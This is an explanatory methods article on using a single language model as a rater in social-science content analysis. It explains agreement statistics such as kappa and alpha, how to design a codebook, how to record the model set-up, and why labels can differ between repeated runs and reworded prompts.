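# Using one AI model as the rater in a research project: reliability, self-confirmation and independent re-coding

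## What a rater does and how agreement is measured

Content analysis is a social-science method that turns texts into data by labelling them according to written rules. A team reads newspaper articles, speeches or interview answers, records whether each one has some property, and analyses the records statistically. For most of the method's history people did the reading, with some help from software that counted words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do it far more cheaply from instructions in ordinary prose. For example, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) describes business strategy researchers who use models to classify and score business plans, investor pitches and company disclosures, and treat the answers as data.

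The simplest version of this design uses one model. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 passages and wants to know which of them state a particular concept. She writes a codebook, which contains the definitions and rules a rater uses to assign labels, and puts it in the prompt. She gives the model one passage at a time and stores one answer for each, either "present" or "absent". The model with its fixed prompt is the rater, and a person using the same codebook would be one too. Suppose also that 1,000 of the passages (10%) actually state the concept. The researcher does not know this, but knowing it helps us work out how the rater's mistakes affect her results.

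Sorting passages into "present" and "absent" is classification. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) separates such judgments of kind from judgments of magnitude, such as how prominent the concept is on a scale from 0 to 10. Scoring magnitude adds a complication, because being one point off is a smaller mistake than being six points off.

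Some researchers also give the model a different job, judging whether a concept or a whole category scheme is sound, including whether the categories are distinct and the definition is coherent. The codebook can't settle this, because it is what's being judged. Camuffo and colleagues make a related distinction between a coder and a judge. They want the researcher to choose the criteria and the model to apply them as a trained coder would. Content analysts designed their agreement statistics for coders, who assign many items to a fixed set of labels. A verdict on whether a scheme is sound is a single answer to a single question, which gives those statistics very little data.

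### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is how much repeated or separate ratings of the same items agree, and validity is how well the labels measure the intended concept. Researchers want validity because a label in social science usually stands in for something else. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) describes the label as a proxy for a construct in the text and treats reliability as a precondition of valid measurement. If two raters with the same codebook disagree about a passage, either one of them is wrong or the codebook does not settle the case.

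Agreement does not show that the ratings are correct. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two witnesses of the same event can share a prejudice and both be mistaken. A single rater can also be consistently wrong. Suppose the model marks "present" whenever a passage names the concept, even if the passage names it only to reject it. Ten runs (complete passes over the same passages with the same model, prompt and settings) could agree perfectly and all contain the same errors.

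Perfect consistency was once considered an advantage of computer coding. In *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) put the reliability of programs that follow fixed rules at 100%, while warning that the people who write the rules make mistakes and that word counts may miss the meaning of a text. A language model usually draws its answer from a probability distribution, so researchers need to test whether it gives the same answer when it codes the same text again. They need to test human raters for consistency too. McHugh, in an introduction to agreement statistics for medical researchers, cites a study of spinal X-ray measurements in which coefficients for a single rater's consistency ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

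Describing a rater's errors requires both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the rater labels as cases, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it labels as non-cases. If 1,000 of 10,000 passages are true cases, a model that labels every passage "absent" has 90% accuracy and 100% specificity, but zero sensitivity. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of social-desirability bias in model labels, therefore recommends that researchers check errors class by class rather than rely on average accuracy.

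A much better model, with sensitivity and specificity both at 95%, finds 950 of the 1,000 passages that state the concept. It also wrongly labels 5% of the other 9,000 passages, or 450, as "present". Almost a third of its 1,400 "present" labels are therefore still wrong.

Calculating sensitivity or specificity requires knowing the right answers, which researchers usually don't. McHugh quotes Jacob Cohen, the statistician who introduced kappa, as saying that judgments typically come with "no criterion" of correctness. Researchers instead use reference labels, usually human ones, which also contain errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that when a model disagrees with these labels, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may support both readings. Researchers can still measure agreement between raters, because that doesn't require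 knowing the right answers.

### Why content analysts use at least two coders

Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, ranks three kinds of evidence about coded data. The weakest is stability, when one coder gets the same result after coding the same documents again. Replicability is stronger, and requires different coders, working separately from the same instructions, to produce the same data. Accuracy, or a match with a trusted standard, is the strongest, but such standards rarely exist, and where one does, there is little reason to code the material again. Content analysts therefore normally test replicability.

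Agreement between raters is mainly a test of the codebook. A different team should be able to produce the same data from the written rules. Lacy and colleagues therefore ask for at least two coders, preferably three, who work independently, at least one of whom did not help write the rules. Someone who helped write the rules has in effect had extra training, and may apply distinctions that were never written down.

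Keeping raters separate matters for the same reason. Krippendorff lists ways in which teams raise their agreement without making their data more replicable. They recruit close acquaintances or people with a stake in the outcome, train them without documenting the training, let them discuss what the instructions mean, or settle doubtful cases by consensus. Artstein and Poesio add that experts who have collaborated for years may agree because they know what the study is for. In all these cases the raters do agree, but partly because of something other than the codebook and the text.

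### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, or observed agreement, is the share of items to which both raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters who guess will also agree some of the time. How often they do depends on the number of labels and how common each one is.

Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

kappa = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

Ao is the observed agreement. Ae is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. The denominator of the fraction is the maximum possible agreement above chance, and the numerator is the agreement above chance that the raters reached.

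For example, two raters might read 100 of the passages and each mark 10 as "present", with 5 passages marked by both.

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: present | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: absent | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 5 + 85 = 90 passages, so Ao is 0.90. By chance, both would choose "present" for 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the passages and "absent" for 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, which makes Ae 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, which means the raters achieved less than half of the agreement attainable beyond chance.

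Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. For two raters, two labels and no gaps in the data, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

In slightly simplified notation, d is the number of passages on which the raters differ, which is 10. The total number of labels, n, is 200, because each passage has two. Of these, n₀ = 180 are "absent" and n₁ = 20 are "present". Alpha is 1 − (199 × 10) / (180 × 20), or about 0.45.

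Kappa and alpha are close here, and Artstein and Poesio report that they generally are. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label, while alpha pools both raters' labels. Hayes and Krippendorff object that systematic disagreement can inflate kappa. If one rater marks far more passages than the other, the expected agreement falls, which raises kappa for the same observed agreement. Artstein and Poesio think the choice should depend on the purpose, and they too prefer a pooled coefficient for testing whether a coding procedure is reproducible.

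Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and it can weight a disagreement by its size, which makes it suitable for scores. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale, according to whether each article made a political challenger look like a sure loser, a likely winner or something in between. Most of the disagreements were a single step apart, and alpha was 0.76 when the calculation treated the steps as ranks but only 0.48 when it treated them as unrelated categories.

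### The 0.8 threshold and the problem of rare categories

Content analysts customarily look for a coefficient of at least 0.8. Artstein and Poesio trace the custom to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook, which treated values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more lenient scale from 1977, on which the 0.44 above counts as "moderate", but McHugh would place little confidence in anything below 0.60. None of these thresholds was set by showing that conclusions become unreliable below it. Lacy and colleagues say that the question of how high a coefficient should be has no definitive answer and needs empirical research.

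Published work often falls below the customary thresholds for agreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers on language technology report their human annotation, found that its own human coders agreed exactly in 79.2% of cases, with an alpha of 0.585. The best of the six models it tested reached 79.9%. That model did about as well as the human coders, but their alpha was below even the customary minimum for tentative conclusions.

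Rare categories make the threshold much harder to reach. In the worked case, "absent" is so common that two raters marking at random would agree on 82 of 100 passages. If each label had covered half the passages, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, kappa comes close to the share of one rater's positive labels that the other rater also gave. Here that share is 5 out of 10. To get past 0.8, the two raters would need to agree on 9 of their 10 positives.

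Many statisticians regard kappa's dependence on how common a category is as a defect. Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and make their errors independently. If half the passages state the concept, their kappa is 0.81. If only 10% do, it drops to 0.61, although the raters are just as skilled. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes this effect to the interaction between the raters' error rates and the frequency of the category. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, kappa does not account for raters' ability to recognise correctly that most cases belong to one class, and it unrealistically assumes that they always guess.

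Several alternatives to kappa give much higher values. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, include the worked case, with its labels swapped, among their test tables. Kappa is 0.44 there, while Gwet's AC1 and Bangdiwala's B-statistic, which react less to lopsided categories, are both 0.88. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic. Lacy and colleagues also make a practical complaint that coefficients which do badly on rare categories make it hard to publish research on near-absences, such as the long-standing scarcity of minority and elderly characters in film and television.

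Artstein and Poesio defend the low values. They argue that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement. The example of the two raters with 95% sensitivity and specificity supports their argument, at least for a project like the one here. When half the passages state the concept, one in twenty of a rater's positive labels is wrong; when 10% do, almost one in three is wrong. The raters are no worse in the second case, but more of their positive labels are wrong, and those are the labels the researcher wants to use. A value of 0.88 in the worked case comes mostly from the 85 passages that neither rater marked, so it is of little use to someone studying the others.

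It is sensible to report enough for readers to see how the raters agreed and disagreed. Lacy and colleagues suggest reporting both percent agreement and alpha, and adding AC1 when agreement is high but alpha is low. They also repeat Krippendorff's advice to include extra items from rare categories in the reliability test. With two labels, the full table of four counts can be reported in little more space than a coefficient.

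### What a second rating is worth

All these statistics assume that the raters worked separately, and none of them can show whether they did. If a second rater copied the first one's labels, kappa would be 1.

How much a second rating adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first rater's. The earlier model marked 1,400 passages as "present", 950 of them correctly, so each positive label has a 68% chance of being right. A second rater with the same sensitivity and specificity but independent errors would confirm about 902 of the 950 correct labels and only about 22 of the 450 false ones, so a positive label that both raters gave would be right about 98% of the time. If the second rater instead made every mistake the first one made, it would confirm all 1,400 labels, and each would still have a 68% chance of being right despite the perfect agreement.

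A second rating therefore counts as evidence to the extent that its errors do not depend on the first. Keeping the raters apart is necessary but may not be enough, because raters who have never been in contact can still have correlated errors. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who agree less often than two like-minded analysts would but whose advice deserves more trust when both say "buy".

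The researcher with one model and one label per passage has no second rating, so she cannot calculate an agreement statistic. She does not know whether the model would give the same label if she ran it again, which Krippendorff calls stability and which is easy to test. She also does not know whether the label came from the passage. If the passages, or discussions of them, were in the model's training data, the model could be relying on that data instead of the text in the prompt, and a repeat run might well return the same label for the same reason. Finally, she cannot tell whether a separate rater, given only the codebook and the passage, would agree. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The model that marks every mention of the concept, including rejections, could base each label on the passage and give the same labels on every run, but still disagree with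 a separate rater.

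## Defining the categories and fixing the set-up

A model that marks every mention of a concept may be following its instructions. If the codebook has no rule for a passage that names the concept only to reject it, either label is defensible. A human coder would probably ask which to use, but Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, warn that a model "fails silently", returning a plausible label with no sign that the rules were unclear. A researcher who uses only a model no longer gets the questions from human coders that used to force researchers to write precise definitions.

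### What the codebook has to settle

Halterman and Keith compare four codebooks that researchers use to identify protests in text. One, from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, requires at least three participants and excludes events where the protesters are violent. Another, from the Crowd Counting Consortium, sets no minimum and includes violent protests. A report of angry young people smashing shop windows could therefore count as a protest under the second codebook but not the first. The right definition depends on the research question, so a researcher who prompts the model only with "Is this a protest?" leaves the definition to the model.

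A codebook can define a concept by its name alone, by a dictionary definition, or by a stipulative definition, which a researcher writes for one project to specify what to include and exclude. Halterman and Keith recommend stipulative definitions for most social science and suggest two tests of whether a definition is complete enough. Experts in the field should agree that it covers every aspect that could affect the results, and two expert coders working separately with only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. A codebook needs to pass both tests because two coders might happen to fill the same gap in the same way.

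Gaps in the codebook are hard to repair later. Halterman and Keith simulated 10,000 documents in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent ones strongly lowered it. When the codebook excluded violent events, a statistical correction based on 1,000 expert labels recovered the true effect on average, even though the model's labels contained errors. But the corrected estimate stayed wrong if the codebook did not mention violence, no matter how accurate the model was, because the experts followed the same incomplete rules.

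### A poor entry and a good one

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) proposes a codebook format for both people and models. Each category has a label, a short definition, notes on what else counts and what does not, and examples with explanations. The prompt ends with a reminder of how to format the answer.

Suppose that the concept in the 10,000 passages is the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious possible harm before the evidence is complete. A poor entry would be: "Does this passage state the precautionary principle? Answer yes or no." A better one might look like this:

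| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Labels | PRESENT, ABSENT or CANNOT DETERMINE |
| Unit | Label one whole passage. Use only the words in it. If any sentence qualifies, the passage is PRESENT. |
| Definition | The author asserts that people should act to prevent a serious possible harm even though the evidence for it is incomplete. |
| Include | Assertions that do not use the name "precautionary principle". Assertions about a single field, such as pesticides. |
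| Exclude | Passages that only name the principle, reject it, or report that someone else holds it. General advice to be careful. Calls to act against a proven harm. |
| Borderline: PRESENT | "Nobody has shown that the dye kills fish, but we should ban it before we find out." The author wants action despite the uncertainty. |
| Borderline: ABSENT | "Ministers cited the precautionary principle and closed a harmless industry." The author reports the principle and criticises its use. |
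| CANNOT DETERMINE | Use this only when the passage lacks words that would settle the label, as in "That is why we support it." Do not use it because a complete passage is difficult. |
| Output | Reply with one label and nothing else. |

The exclusions could change the results considerably. Suppose 400 of the 9,000 passages that do not state the principle either reject it or attribute it to someone else. With the poor entry, a model could reasonably mark all 400 as "present", which would raise the estimated share from 10% to 14% even if the model made no other mistake. Exclusions also have to cover neighbouring concepts, because a model that codes one concept at a time is not shown the others. Halterman and Keith give the example of a drone strike, which a model might label an assassination if it was not told that the codebook had a separate category for assassinations by drone.

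The unit matters because longer texts have more room for the concept, so a finding that 10% of articles state it is not comparable with a finding that 10% of sentences do. In *Codebook LLMs*, one dataset has labels for sentences or parts of sentences from party manifestos, while another has labels for whole news articles.

The "cannot determine" option is for passages that do not contain enough information. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) found that when models labelled toxic comments, their least confident errors were mostly on fragments from game chats, such as "noob" or "bot". Whether these are toxic depends on the surrounding conversation, which the models were not given. If the only options are "present" and "absent", the model has to guess, and those guesses can't be distinguished from its other labels.

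A model may still ignore parts of a good entry. *Codebook LLMs* describes a simple test for this. The researcher adds a rule that the category does not apply to documents that mention an elephant, then tries the codebook with and without the rule, on documents with and without a sentence about elephants. The label should change only when both the rule and the sentence are present. The two small models that Halterman and Keith tested this way did poorly. Those models are now well out of date, but the test works with any model.

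### What published studies do

Few published studies define their concepts this carefully. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, screened 2,143 papers published in eight leading journals between 2022 and September 2025. They found 27 that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, and these contained 50 measurement tasks. The model labelled or coded data in 47 of the tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three.

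In 29 of the 50 tasks, the researchers named the concept only with a word or short phrase and did not define it. In one task, they asked the model whether a post was offensive without defining "offensive". Seven tasks had a dictionary-style definition in the prompt, and only four had a detailed one with inclusion and exclusion criteria.

Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks in six papers, and five of those tasks produced data for the paper's main study. When researchers did validate, they usually compared the model's labels with human labels or with another program's output. In one case, the human reference sample was 50 posts out of 68,000. The small number of posts is a bigger problem than the small fraction. If 10% of the posts were true cases, the sample would contain about five of them, and a model that labelled all five correctly could still have a sensitivity as low as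 48% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval).

The audit covers early adopters in prestigious journals, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Two people each coded a different half of the papers, and one then reviewed the other's work, so the audit's own coding was not fully independent.

Desai and colleagues think that researchers should always write a precise definition, mainly so that they can check the labels against it, but need not always put it in the prompt. They cite *Codebook LLMs* as evidence that detailed definitions can make a model perform worse. That evidence is thin, because the one small model that did better with the bare label than with one of the partial codebook entries did best with the complete entry. It seems safer to include the definition and check the labels.

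### When the model gets the wrong definition

A prompt can also contain a clear definition that is wrong for the task. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary by the researchers who conducted the toxicity study, gives the example of a player who tells another "you are awful at this". The comment may be toxic under an online game's rules, but it is not hate speech because it does not target a protected group.

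The study, from the California Institute of Technology, tested nine models on five datasets of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. The models labelled the comments using the matching definition and then using mismatched ones, mostly taken from the other datasets. They also gave each label a confidence score from 0 to 100.

The mismatched definitions changed how many comments the models marked. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, they marked 7 to 12 percentage points too few. With a broad definition from gaming, they marked 13 points too many. Accuracy averaged 82.0% with the matching definitions and between 76.4% and 82.6% with the mismatched ones. Average confidence hardly changed, at 88.1% with the matching definitions and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the mismatched ones.

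The model's confidence did not reveal the problem because it was confidence in the label given the instructions. A model given a hate-speech definition can be highly confident that "you are awful at this" does not qualify, since nothing in the prompt shows that the researcher wanted the gaming definition. A human coder with the wrong codebook could be just as confident. Casanova and colleagues eventually explain the confidence this way, as conditional on the instructions. That is more convincing than their earlier description of it as a calibration failure, which they based on the view that models should be less certain when instructions conflict with their training.

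One mismatched definition produced slightly higher accuracy than the matching ones. Casanova and colleagues suggest that the human labels in some datasets may follow a different rule from the official definition. If so, a model that follows the official definition exactly would score lower.

The right definition does not correct every mistake. When a model given only the concept's name had mislabelled a comment, adding definitions, examples or other improvements to the prompt corrected the label 34.8% of the time. The figure was 20.8% for mistakes the model had made with over 90% confidence.

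Casanova and colleagues therefore suggest asking a model to explain the concept in its own words before giving it the codebook. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. This correlation is strong enough to make the check worthwhile, but not to replace a test on labelled passages. The study used older models, so the percentages may differ for current ones, but the point about confidence would apply to any rater.

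### What to record before labelling

Changing the prompt, the model or its settings in effect creates a new rater, so the researcher should fix all three before the main run and record them. The last column of this table shows how many of the 50 tasks that Desai and colleagues audited came with this information.

| Item | What to record | Tasks that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the run | 48 |
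| Prompt | Full text, including the codebook and examples | 45 |
| Settings | Temperature (which controls randomness), other sampling settings and length limits, including defaults | 26 |
| Refusals and unusable replies | What counts as one, how many there were and what happened to them | 21 |
| Parsing | The rule that turns a reply into a label | 6 |

The figure of 48 for the model overstates how many papers identified it, because many gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which has covered many different models. The date matters because a provider can change the system behind a name without announcing it.

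Parsing a model's replies can introduce errors. A program that searches replies for the word "present" would count "The principle is not present" as a positive label. Models also break format rules. In *Codebook LLMs*, 45% of a sample of one small model's replies to manifesto sentences did not follow the instructions, for example because they contained several labels. A strict rule would accept only an exact match with one of the allowed labels and count everything else as a failure.

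Researchers handle refusals in different ways. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded texts which triggered a content filter and another that kept asking until the model gave a number. Either approach can bias the results if the model refuses some kinds of passage more than others. If the model refuses 200 of 10,000 passages and correctly marks 1,000 of the rest as "present", dropping the refusals gives a share of 10.2%, but the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 12%. Reporting that range takes no extra effort. Refusals should also have their own code, separate from "cannot determine", because a refusal may be unrelated to whether the passage contains enough information.

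### Four sources of error and two reporting standards

A good record of the set-up does not show which part is causing errors. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc, 2024) proposes a workflow, SILICON, that separates four possible sources of error: the codebook, the human reference labels, the wording and layout of the prompt around the codebook, and the model. Researchers change one at a time and measure the effect on agreement.

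In six tasks, replacing a first-draft codebook with one that coders had refined over several rounds raised the kappa between GPT-4o and the human labels by 0.1 to 0.5. However, the human coders had used the refined codebook, so when GPT-4o used the draft, it was scored against a definition it had not seen, an asymmetry that Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison shows that the codebook strongly affects the labels, but it is weaker evidence that the refined version measures the concept better.

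Cheng and colleagues compared human coders who had helped develop the codebook with coders who had only received it. The developers agreed with each other more in every task. When coding the intent of customer-service messages, their average kappa was 0.61, against 0.23 for the others. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the developers provide better reference labels. Lacy and colleagues' warning about coders who help write the rules suggests another reading, that some of the rules were never written down. The model has only the written codebook, so a kappa of 0.23 among people who were also given only the codebook is a reason to keep working on it.

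The layout of the prompt made no statistically detectable difference, but the choice of model did. No model was best at every task. Kappa for spotting where a conversation breaks down ranged from 0.22 to 0.74.

Cheng and colleagues also give a formula for how much correlated errors inflate agreement with the reference labels. With two labels, and assuming that the reference labels are wrong equally often for both, it becomes:

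R = (1 − 2e) × T + e + J

R is the model's agreement with the reference labels, T is its true accuracy, and e is the error rate of the reference labels. J is the extra agreement from correlated errors. If the model and the reference labels are each 95% accurate, R is 90.5% when their errors are independent and 100% when their errors are identical.

The other two proposals are mainly about design and reporting. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) require researchers to report the exact model version, the date and the settings they chose, and to publish their prompts, with exceptions for confidential material. They recommend also reporting default settings and sharing the model's full replies.

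Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) list 45 questions in *LLJ Cards* for anyone who uses a model as a judge, and they count data labelling as judging. Some questions are about decisions that a list of settings would leave out, such as whether anyone should measure the concept at all, which other prompts the researchers tried, and why they stopped revising. The reason for stopping matters because a researcher who revises the prompt until it does well on a test sample has fitted it to that sample and needs fresh passages for the final check. None of the questions is about refusals.

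Experiments support SILICON, while the guidelines came from discussion among 22 researchers and the cards from a review of the literature. The researcher with 10,000 passages could combine them, using the cards while planning, SILICON's comparisons during a pilot, and the "must" items from the guidelines as the minimum for her methods section.

### What survives when the provider withdraws the model

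Providers can withdraw commercial models before a study is published. Cheng and colleagues note that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from its user interface in 2025, brought it back, and retired it again in 2026. Once a provider has withdrawn a model completely, researchers cannot repeat the run, label new passages with the model or test a different prompt on it.

Recording a model's settings does not guarantee that its ratings can be reproduced later. Some providers supply a fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration behind a reply. Baltes and colleagues explain that a fingerprint can reveal a change but cannot restore the old configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical replies even while the model is available. Baltes and colleagues also cite a review of 85 software-engineering papers, 18 of which used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five of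 the 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the original results.

If a project saves the passages, the model's raw replies and the parsing rule, another researcher can rebuild the labels, rerun every later analysis and compare the labels with new human ones. If it also saves the codebook, she can have a different rater code the passages again. Krippendorff ranks this as stronger evidence than rerunning the original model, which would test only stability.

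Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, offer further protection. Cheng and colleagues recommend testing one as a backup. In all five main tasks where a closed model did best, at least one open model showed no statistically detectable difference in accuracy. That does not prove the models were equally good. If a test has 200 items and exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 6 percentage points.

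Even if the two models were equally accurate, each labelling 90% of the passages correctly, they could disagree on as many as 20%, or 2,000 of the 10,000. The researcher should therefore run her final analysis on both sets of labels and report whether the conclusion changes. She can still do this after the provider withdraws the closed model, if she has saved its labels.

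## Testing whether the model gives the same label twice

Some of the researcher's 10,000 labels might change if she repeated the run, reworded the instructions or used a newer version of the model. She needs to test each of these separately, because a model could repeat its labels perfectly under one prompt and still give different ones under a paraphrase. Camuffo and colleagues also use separate measures of agreement between runs, between prompts and between models.

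Reiss warned in 2023 that ChatGPT could label the same text differently on different runs. Later studies measured how often this happens, with results ranging from an alpha of 0.27 to identical labels for more than 5,000 texts.

### What temperature does, and why zero may not be enough

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate:

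p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of token i, and the sum covers all tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model has a 70% chance of answering "present" for a passage and a 30% chance of answering "absent". Two runs would then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0.5, the chance of "present" rises to 84%, and two runs would disagree 26% of the time. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score instead. Every run then answers "present", even if the right label is "absent".

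A hosted model's output can still vary at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A provider's servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order of the additions.

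Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the main source for this explanation, concludes that results vary mainly because the load on the servers changes, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the same request may land in a different batch next time. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the sampling repeatable but doesn't control which batch a request lands in.

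According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences can change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. If the model replies with only a label, its labels should therefore change mostly on borderline passages. A model that writes out its reasoning first encounters many more near-ties, and one changed word can affect everything after it.

### How often a second run changes the label

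Unstable labels tend to cluster in a minority of items. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions and pick the better answer or declare a tie. Each model judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict, averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. About a third of the questions had no flips, while eight questions per model had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. At temperature 0, with ten runs per pair, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

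These figures probably overstate the instability of ordinary labelling, because Yagubyan chose pairs of similarly good answers and changed their order at random between runs. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips at temperature 0 to the provider's servers, but a model that tends to pick whichever answer comes first would also produce them. On the other hand, a flip rate is lower than the chance that two runs disagree. If 20% of runs depart from the majority on a two-way choice, two runs picked at random will disagree 32% of the time.

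*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found much lower consistency with three open-weight models. Each model labelled the same material three times with the same prompt and settings, and alpha measured how closely the model's three sets of labels agreed.

| Model | Is the summary consistent with the article? | Which chatbot conversation is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
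| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

None of these values reaches the customary threshold of 0.8. On the chatbot conversations, even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Haldar and Hockenmaier also tried up to ten runs and found no significant change in the models' consistency, so three runs seem to be enough to estimate it.

A model's overall score can stay stable while its individual labels change between runs. Qwen3's accuracy on the summaries had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points between runs, even though its alpha was below 0.8. In *Memory Is All You Need* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2025), two models labelled political sentences for nostalgia ten times at temperature 0.7, and the standard deviation of their overall F1 score (which combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are right)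 was between 0.003 and 0.017. Two runs with the same score can be wrong about different passages, so the researcher needs to compare their labels passage by passage.

Some models give almost the same labels when they repeat a task. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, used GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 to judge how later astronomy papers had dealt with 90 research questions. The model gave each question one label for its outcome, such as "answered" or "not addressed", and another for whether later work supported or refuted its premise. Two repeat runs matched the original outcome labels with kappas of 0.95 and 0.91, and agreement on the premise labels was nearly as high.

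von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, went further, with 5,072 answers from Germans who had explained why they take part in surveys. Three models sorted the answers into 22 categories twice at temperature 0. The intraclass correlation between the two runs was between 0.94 and 1.00. That coefficient is meant for scores and not for unordered categories, so its exact size means little, but one of the models, Mistral NeMo, gave identical labels in both runs. It was far from the most accurate. The best was GPT-4o, and its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was still only about 0.7 until the team trained it further on answers that people had already coded.

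Repeatability can also differ between concepts in the same project. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models coded lyrics for several psychological themes. Labels for self-esteem were consistently the most stable, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two ratings) of 0.80 to 0.83 in three sets of repeated ratings. Labels for recognition-seeking were generally less stable. A researcher who codes several concepts should therefore report repeatability separately for each one.

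### A comparison with a human who codes again

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compares how consistent models and a person are when they repeat the same labelling task. They divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each with one of seven plot functions, such as "contact", "disruption" or "return". Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each did this ten times, and one expert, Shvets, did it three times. The models' labels agreed across runs with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, while the expert's kappas were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert was much more consistent about where segments began, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73.

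The models' runs were almost simultaneous, while the expert waited between five weeks and ten months and could have changed her mind or forgotten earlier decisions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models are more reliable readers. Shvets treats these as two different kinds of reliability and compares them only qualitatively. A fairer test would also wait months before repeating the models' runs, by which time the providers might have changed the models.

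All the readers received the names of the seven functions but no definitions. The expert had invented the scheme, so unfamiliarity cannot explain her low kappas, but without written rules a rater has to decide a lot afresh each time. The lack of definitions may also explain why models from 2026 had kappas as low as 0.50. One expert is too few to show how consistent people usually are.

### The same instructions in different words

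Rewording the prompt often changes more labels than running the same prompt again. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* measures the effect of rewording with 20 prompts meant to be equivalent, ten formal and ten conversational. At temperature 0, two small models used each prompt to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for, such as a number, a person or a location. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39.2% to 75.6%. GPT-4o mini was most accurate when told to examine the meaning of the question and identify the expected type of answer, and least accurate when asked what kind of answer someone would expect if they asked the question.

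Both prompts listed the six categories without defining them, which may have made the wording matter more. Cheng and colleagues included a full codebook in their prompts and found no detectable effect from changing the layout around it. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives the researcher another reason to finish her codebook before she tests paraphrases.

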